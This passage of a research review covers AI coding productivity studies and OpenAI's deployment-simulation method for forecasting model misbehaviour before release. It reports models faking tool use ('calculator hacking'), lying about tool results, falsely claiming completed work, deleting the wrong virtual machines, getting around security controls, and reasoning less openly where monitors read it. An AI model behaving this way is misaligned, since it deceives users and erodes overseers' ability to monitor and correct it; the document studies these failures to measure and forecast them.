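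The 19% figure was measured with models that are now old. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers returning from the original study and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

These estimates are probably too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30–50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial would measure no saving.

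METR concluded that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence about how much. Asking developers directly isn't a good substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people who used AI for work reported a median threefold increase in speed, but the 2025 trial had shown how wrong such impressions can be. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group in the survey.

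### From passing tests to acceptable code

The trials compare using AI with not using it, so they don't identify what is wrong with a benchmark. METR (2026) examined one possible problem, automatic scoring, by having people judge solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks instead. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions from three of the benchmark's projects. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a solution.

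Maintainers disagree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept. Some didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

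The difference also affected comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 had a higher automatic score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because more of its solutions passed the tests, but many of the additional passing solutions were poorly written, so the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this estimate was sensitive to which models METR included.

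The study probably understates what a developer could get from these models, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback. A maintainer who wrote "please follow our naming rules" might have received an acceptable second version. The results show that a score of 60% shouldn't be read as a forecast that the agent will finish 60% of a project's issues, though METR says they don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

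### Why usage logs can mislead

Most of this evidence against benchmarks comes from structured studies in realistic settings, not from logs of ordinary use. Bean and colleagues assigned the scenarios, Becker and colleagues randomised access to AI, and METR hid the authorship of the code. Logs of ordinary use lack those controls, so a comparison based on them could easily rank the wrong model higher.

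Suppose a company uses two models. The stronger one completes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and the weaker one completes 90% and 40%. Employees know this, so they give most of the hard tasks to the stronger model.

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Success rate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 67% |
| Weaker model | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |

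The stronger model is better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is 13 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each model received equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the stronger one would complete 77.5% and the weaker one 65%. An analyst could correct for the paradox by comparing the models separately on easy and hard tasks, but only if the logs recorded each task's difficulty.

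In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five agents made in late 2024 and 2025. Projects accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate in both categories but ranked third overall, partly because new features made up more than half of its pull requests. The sample included only 139 pull requests from Claude Code, so its exact rank is uncertain.

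Agents can still differ when researchers compare them on the same type of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked only at changes meant to make software run faster. Within library projects alone, the share of changes accepted ranged from 87% for OpenAI's Codex to 9% for the agent Devin. But users may still have given some agents easier tasks than others within the same category.

Results also depend on which records a study includes. GitHub Copilot's acceptance rate was 68% in Pinna and colleagues' data but 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Pinna and colleagues counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which may explain some of the difference.

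Users also correct a model's output. If employees in the example repaired half of the weaker model's 20 failures before saving their work, a count of finished tasks would put that model's success rate at 90%.

METR (2026) encountered several of these problems when it tried to measure time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. METR regards these ratios as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain.

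One reason is that people mostly use AI for tasks where they expect it to succeed, so the transcripts can't show how it would do on the tasks they kept for themselves. The judge also tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, though that user may have given up in frustration.

Another reason is that AI changes which tasks people do. If a developer spends one hour with AI on a chart that would otherwise have taken ten, the log shows a tenfold saving. But if the developer would never have made the chart by hand, the real gain is only the chart's value. METR (2026) therefore separately measures the time saved on old tasks, the time saved on new tasks and the change in the value of people's work.

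The same problem affects large figures reported by companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

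### When Claude Fable 5 was unavailable

Logs are more informative when something other than the user's judgment decides which model does the work. This happened when a US export control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days starting June 12, 2026. Hua (2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*.

Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects. During the suspension, most of their pull requests that credited Claude named Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Hua compared changes in these developers' work with changes in the work of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This removes any effect that applied equally to both groups, such as a holiday.

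The share of pull requests merged into a project within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, which would dilute the measured effect. Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that did use it. Neither result was statistically significant.

Hua also compared the same developers' work in the week before and the week after each of five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. The merge rate fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. Developers chose when to upgrade and may have given the new models harder tasks, so this result is less reliable than the one from the suspension.

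These are the most recent field results on whether higher coding scores lead to more finished work, and they show no sign of a large increase in merge rates. But merging is a poor measure of success in this sample. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could have raised that rate by at most about 7 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged in under half an hour.

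A merge in these projects therefore often means only that a developer was satisfied with their own work. The merge rate could have stayed the same even if Fable 5 helped people write better code or attempt more ambitious changes.

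## Do replayed conversations forecast misbehaviour better than tests do?

Hua could compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 only after developers had used both. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a forecast sooner, especially of misbehaviour, because a problem found in usage logs has already affected users. Deployment simulation is meant to provide the benefits of real traffic before release by using the new model to replay old conversations.

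The main evidence on whether this works comes from a June 2026 study of OpenAI's models by Williams and colleagues, also the source of the evaluation awareness measurements described earlier. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so they could forecast only three releases.

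The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of output that OpenAI disallows, such as hateful content or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task.

The study compares three ways to forecast these behaviours. The first uses the previous model's rate in production, a purely passive record. The second, deployment simulation, runs the new model on natural conversations. The third uses a set of difficult test prompts.

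### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
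4. A grader with fixed instructions labels each reply for each known behaviour. The share of replies with the behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write the simulated rate of a behaviour c as r_c(X→Y), where model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. The real rate after release is r_c(X). The forecast is then

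r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X→Y)

For example, 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The approximation can fail if people talk to the new model about different things or if the replay differs from the real product.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

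The method grew out of *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll published on OpenAI's research blog in December 2025. That post supplied most of the deception categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) claims only that the method could predict whether a behaviour would become far more common.

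The earlier research also covered calculator hacking, a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases. Their later audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 found the behaviour, so the method could have caught it before release. They regard this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour they already knew about.

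### The forecasts it has to beat

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 replies, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 17.9. This method requires only reading the old model's logs, and it will be hard to improve on when successive models behave alike, but it can never predict that a behaviour will become more common.

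The other alternative is Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models gave poor replies. They therefore differ from the replayed conversations mainly in how OpenAI selected them, which is why Williams and colleagues treat them as a strong baseline. For the same reason, the comparison provides little evidence about tests with invented scenarios.

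Because the prompts are so difficult, their failure rates are far too high to use as forecasts. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the prompts about hate, while its rate in production was 0.039%, about 146 times lower. To convert one into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of past results:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of test prompts that a model failed and q is how often it misbehaves in production. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as many prompts should misbehave twice as often in real use. Each of the nine behaviours that the tests cover had its own line, fitted to results from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so each line had two unknowns and only three data points.

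For sexual content, the forecast was less than half the real rate. GPT-5 failed 5.4% of the prompts and had a production rate of 69.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 failed more prompts (6.6%) but had a lower rate (53.0), and GPT-5.2 failed fewer (3.9%) but had a higher rate (88.7). The fitted line therefore slopes downwards, with α at about −0.96. GPT-5.4 then failed 6.7% of the prompts, which gave a forecast of 53.9, but its real rate was 110.2.

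For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed a single prompt, so the line had almost nothing to fit.

Test scores can also change after publication. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 passed 83.7% of the prompts on non-violent illegal behaviour. In the system card for GPT-5.6 that July, OpenAI gave the same model a score of 99.0%. The company warns that changes in graders, data and policies make scores from different cards hard to compare, but those changes would also alter any line fitted to the scores. A developer with ten past releases and a stable test could probably make much better forecasts from test scores than Williams and colleagues did.

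### Predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall

This question doesn't require a fitted line. The simulation forecasts a rise if the new model's simulated rate is higher than the old model's, and the tests forecast a rise if the new model fails more prompts. Nine behaviours and three releases give 27 comparisons. The simulation was correct in 20 of them and the tests in 16.

Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×. Simulation was right in 12 of these (92%) and the tests in 7 (54%). When they included behaviours that the tests don't cover, simulation was right for 84% of the large changes.

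The gap between 92% and 54%, the study's best-known result, depends a good deal on extremism. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer for the test. This is defensible, because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. But the ties show that this test was too easy or too small, which a developer could fix. The simulated rates for extremism were also only about 1 in 100,000, so simulation's correct answers there probably depended on a handful of replies.

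Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the tests were right in 7 of 10. The two methods then differed only on violent wrongdoing, where the tests twice predicted a rise but the real rate fell. Neither method predicted the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

Most of these results are also retrospective. The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases. Simulation got all four right and the tests got two, which favours simulation, but four cases are very few.

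### Predicting how often it will happen

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between the simulated and real rates of 20 behaviours across three releases. The median multiplicative error was 1.5×, and the largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

The correlation overstates how well simulation forecasts misbehaviour. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the most common of the 20 behaviours was about 146 times as frequent as the rarest, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation with the real rates. The correlation, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for using the previous model's rate as the forecast. Both forecasts have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

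Similar averages can hide large differences, as three behaviours show. The rates are per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Error | Previous model's rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6× | 17.9 | 2.2× |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.04× | 65.0 | 3.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 21× | 11.0 | 3.2× |

The simulation forecast a rise in hate, but only about a third of the actual rise. Its error was about 1.6× (39.0 ÷ 25.1). The simulation was more accurate on lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing a tool's output. That rate more than tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's logs, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate.

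The forecast for calculator hacking was worse than having none. Simulation suggested that the behaviour would fall by about 85%, to 17 cases per million replies, but it more than tripled, to 352.

The next table adds the forecasts from the tests, for the nine behaviours they cover. Rates are again per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Estimate from tests |
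|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Other sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
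| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |

The median error here is about 1.9× for the tests, 1.5× for simulation and 1.4× for the previous model's rate. Both forecasts based on ordinary traffic did better than the tests on this measure, and the previous model's rate, which required no new measurement, did best.

Williams and colleagues argue that simulation is most useful when a behaviour's rate changes a lot between models. The simulated rate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but only 3 of the other 9.

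This comparison is somewhat biased against using the previous model's rate as the forecast. The researchers chose the behaviours that changed most, so a forecast of "no change" was bound to do badly. A developer also can't choose behaviours this way before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change.

The developer knows which changes the simulation forecasts. According to the published rates, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The simulated rate was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate for four of them (violent wrongdoing, lying about tools, needless requests for confirmation, and statements that the model was being evaluated), while GPT-5.2's rate was closer for the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking, and claims of real-world experiences). A large forecast change was therefore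 a reason to investigate, but not a reliable prediction.

Part of the problem is that the simulation has its own bias, which gets mixed up with the difference between the models. One solution is to simulate both models and multiply the old model's real rate by the simulated change. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so the forecast would be

17.9 × (25.1 ÷ 14.3) ≈ 31.4

This combined forecast is much closer to the real rate of 39.0 than either 17.9 or 25.1. But across all 27 cases with simulated rates for both models, its median error is 1.41×, compared with 1.47× for the previous model's rate and 1.55× for simulation alone. Such small differences are only weak evidence that adding simulation improves on forecasts from the old logs alone.

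### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. They predicted that simulation would forecast better than using the previous model's rate, that it would forecast better than Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above a certain frequency.

For the first two hypotheses, they didn't use multiplicative error. They used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is correct. If a behaviour occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score per reply is

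−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better. The formula doesn't work when a forecast is zero, so the researchers added half a case to each count and one to the number of replies.

This score gives more weight to common behaviours. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was off by only 2.5× (127.2 against an actual 322.3), but this hurt its score more, relative to the previous model's rate, than its 21× error on calculator hacking. This weighting suits a developer who cares about the total number of incidents, but is less useful to one worried about a rare and serious behaviour.

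The researchers then averaged the differences in score between two methods across the nine behaviours and applied a sign-flip test. If the two methods are equally good, each behaviour's difference was equally likely to favour either one. Nine behaviours give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

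Simulation did not beat the previous model's rate (p = 0.66), and its average score was slightly worse. It did beat the tests (p = 0.047, or 24 of the 512 combinations). The researchers changed the forecasts once and later corrected the data, which matters for interpreting both results.

| Version | Against the previous model's rate | Against the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6, 2026 | Simulation slightly worse, p = 0.64 | Simulation better, p = 0.13 |
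| Revised forecasts, April 20, outcomes still unseen | Simulation better, p = 0.20 | Simulation better, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | Simulation slightly worse, p = 0.66 | Simulation better, p = 0.047 |

The team made the simulation more realistic after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. But OpenAI didn't have these forecasts when it decided to release the model. OpenAI called them "pre-registered" in its announcement without mentioning the revision.

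After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. One had made the test-based forecasts worse. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that number alone changed simulation's average performance from slightly better than using the previous model's rate as the forecast to slightly worse.

Both corrections made simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers chose them to improve their results. They still say simulation's advantage over the tests is not a confirmatory result, because the earlier p-value of 0.006 came from a faulty comparison and they calculated the corrected one after seeing the answers.

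Simulation's advantage over the tests is also concentrated in three behaviours: sexual content, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing account for about 97% of the total. The first two are the cases where the fitted line sloped the wrong way or had nothing to fit. In the third, GPT-5.4 failed no test prompts, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 when the real rate was 11.4. Across the other six behaviours combined, the two methods performed almost equally well.

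Simulation's failure to beat the previous model's rate depends just as heavily on single behaviours. The total would have favoured simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and OpenAI has since described its grader for that behaviour as less precise. But if lying about tools were excluded, simulation would have lost by much more. A test on 20 behaviours from one release can't settle which method is better.

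### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

For the third hypothesis, the researchers had to decide how common a new behaviour must be before they could expect their audit to find it. They assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled conversations. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times, so they limited the chance for each one to 0.5%.

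This gives a threshold of about 2.86 cases per 100,000. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of nine or fewer is about 0.5%. The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of misbehaviour, as the hypothesis predicted.

The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour with ten or more cases. The retrospective discovery of calculator hacking gives that assumption some support, but it is a single example. Rare, harmful behaviours could also fall below the threshold, and replaying ordinary conversations is a poor method for those anyway.

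### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

To find the source of their errors, Williams and colleagues ran an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment (5.4→5.4). This simulation uses the right conversations, so any difference from the real rate must come from the replay itself or from random variation. They call this environment error. Prefix error is the difference between using GPT-5.2's conversations and using GPT-5.4's, with everything else the same. (A prefix is the part of a conversation before the new reply.) The two combine by multiplication:

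r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The environment and prefix errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate of a behaviour is 40, and replay gives 20 with the right conversations and 30 with older ones. The environment error is 2× (40 against 20) and the prefix error is 1.5× (30 against 20), but the forecast of 30 is off by only 1.33×. A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

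The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment error must have been at least 8×.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so small differences in how the replay presented or ran that tool could plausibly have suppressed the behaviour. But the forecast for lying about tools, which also involves tool use, was almost perfect. Either the mismatch affected only some uses of tools, or two errors happened to cancel in that forecast.

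If most of the error does come from software, this is good news for the method, because a company can fix its replay system but can't know in advance what people will ask a new model. The finding also weakens the important objection that old conversations are a poor guide to how people will use a better model. However, the GPT-5 models were fairly similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a new model can do something very different.

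They also found that misbehaviour rates varied a lot while the same model was in service. For the median behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. The variation suggests that the most recent conversations may make better forecasts. The study instead used conversations from a long period, and those with GPT-5.2 ended on January 31, more than a month before GPT-5.4's release. The variation also makes the previous model's rate ambiguous, since that could mean last week's figure or the average over several months.

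### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files or services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would solve this, but the model might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the response that each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, for which they still had the complete code. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

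- the original record of the task, so that an identical command could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would pass as real half the time. The simulated version did so in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra help and in 49.5% with all four kinds.

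This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the two apart, though a more capable judge might. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that simulated tasks passed as real 42% of the time when a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the judge. The models under test had also changed, so the lower figure may not mean that the better judge noticed flaws GPT-5.4 had missed.

Realism matters here only insofar as it makes forecasts more accurate. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real internal use. This suggests that simulating the tools introduced little error, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the model and the tasks came from the same deployment.

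The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, such as deleting cloud data without permission or getting around security controls. OpenAI then saw similar-sized increases when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one case, the model was allowed to delete three virtual machines, couldn't find them, and deleted files on three others instead. However, some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on the old model's traffic.

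### Use since the study

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation, but it has published little new evidence about the accuracy of its ChatGPT forecasts. The obvious next test was GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI published simulated rates in that model's system card, but acknowledged that they were probably meaningfully biased because replays of GPT-5.4 didn't match its real traffic. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of those forecasts infeasible. This was a missed opportunity, because the method's main attraction is that anyone with the logs can check a forecast after release. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future.

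The replay itself seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 continued its own ChatGPT conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Some of the larger errors for misaligned behaviour were too big to be random variation.

OpenAI has also become more careful in its forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared two simulations rather than a simulation and real traffic, so any bias affecting both models equally cancels out. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims of having completed work. It counted a change as significant at p < 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many behaviours, so with about 20 behaviours, one or two would pass that threshold by chance.

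The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. An earlier simulation had missed about 95% of it, so this result would be more convincing with figures from real traffic.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it had for GPT-5.6, some of the drop could reflect worse detection. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a forecast for internal coding traffic but none for ChatGPT.

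Press coverage has sometimes made the evidence sound stronger than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but omits that simulation did not beat the previous model's rate.

Outside OpenAI, the digital bank Nubank uses a related method for its customer service agents, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). It simulates customers and tool responses before release, and can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes. These runs revealed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration, which supports using simulation to catch mistakes early. But Nubank doesn't use the runs to predict how often problems will happen, and it still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers, so its experience doesn't test the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made.

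Their results therefore come from one company, which developed the method, the models and the graders. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the rates of some behaviours could differ there. Other developers could repeat the study on their own logs, but outside researchers would need a public substitute such as WildChat.

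## How far can public records of AI use replace private logs?

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because they worked at OpenAI and had access to its logs. Outsiders usually can't do this. Chatbot conversations are private, so developers rarely share them with academics, safety organisations or each other.

That leaves outsiders with conversations that people volunteered, posts on social media, and catalogues of incidents. Volunteered conversations include many where nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate how often a model misbehaves in them. Posts and catalogues mostly contain failures, which makes it much harder to calculate a rate of misbehaviour.

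### Replaying volunteered conversations

WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released without identifying details. There is good reason to doubt that these chats can forecast the behaviour of newer models, because they are two to three years old and the users knew that strangers might read them. Volunteers can also be unusual in ways that only become clear in a broader sample, as happened with the location data from 57 students.

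In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) could test whether public chats can replace private logs because they work at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates in these replies with each model's rates in real use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

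The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real ones was 0.65. Replays of private conversations had reached 0.91, though for a slightly different set of models and behaviours. Both correlations are higher because the rates vary so widely, by about 10,000-fold in the WildChat study. Individual forecasts could still be far off, and a range that covers 95% of them must allow for an error of about 11× in either direction.

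Williams and colleagues made a closer comparison by forecasting the behaviour of the same three models from both sources. The average multiplicative error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private conversations. If a behaviour occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 20 or 122, and a typical forecast from private data about 29 or 88. The public data are clearly worse, but an auditor could still use them to judge whether to expect dozens of cases or thousands.

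Public records are less useful for comparing similar models. For each of 18 behaviours, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and again by their production rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With five models, swapping the first and third but ranking the rest correctly gives a correlation of 0.6. In the three-model comparison, WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, so anyone using them to choose between two GPT-5 models would be wrong more than a third of the time.

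GPT-5.1 faked web searches, a behaviour called calculator hacking, about as often in the WildChat replays as in real use, although the behaviour first appeared more than a year after the last WildChat conversation. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new fault, at least when the fault depends more on the model than on what people ask it.

An outside auditor might not get results this good. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as the real product, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. Outsiders also can't normally see a model's reasoning, though hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average. Because anyone can download WildChat, a developer could train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the model might then behave better on those prompts than on others.

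It is also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models. Its users were talking to ChatGPT, and only OpenAI has published a check against its own traffic.

### Behaviours tied to agentic work

WildChat is least accurate for behaviours that arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their categories in this group, including lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to carry on working in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours.

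That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× reported in the same article for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, six of which are agentic. Even if the forecasts for all other behaviours had been perfect, with an error of 1×, the agentic errors would have had to average 37×. The two figures must therefore be different kinds of average, and a few extreme misses may account for most of the larger one. It is safer to conclude only that the agentic forecasts were much worse, without relying on the exact ratio.

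The gap is fairly clearly due to short conversations, which give a model few chances to falsely claim to have run a test. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent no more than two messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting. The comparison also somewhat favoured WildChat, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex. Nobody has tested how well public chats predict the behaviour of coding agents, but they would probably do worse still.

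A public collection of agents' work would help, but it would be harder to release than WildChat. A coding agent's record can contain a company's source code, passwords and internal messages, which the user often has no right to share.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies that contained anything misaligned. They didn't give it a list of behaviours to look for, because the companies have different rules about what their models may say.

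Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Petri generates long artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. Supporters of naturalistic records distrust this kind of contrived test. The Petri scores came from Jan Leike's January 2026 essay, and they had to infer the names of some models from their release dates.

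Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both. Together, these figures imply that the rankings differed only in the position of one model, which was two places higher in one ranking than in the other.

This result is a problem for critics of contrived tests. If artificial scenarios and recognisable cues badly distorted Petri's results, its ranking would probably differ from one based on ordinary requests. The artificial setting seems to have made almost no difference, at least to which models ranked worse.

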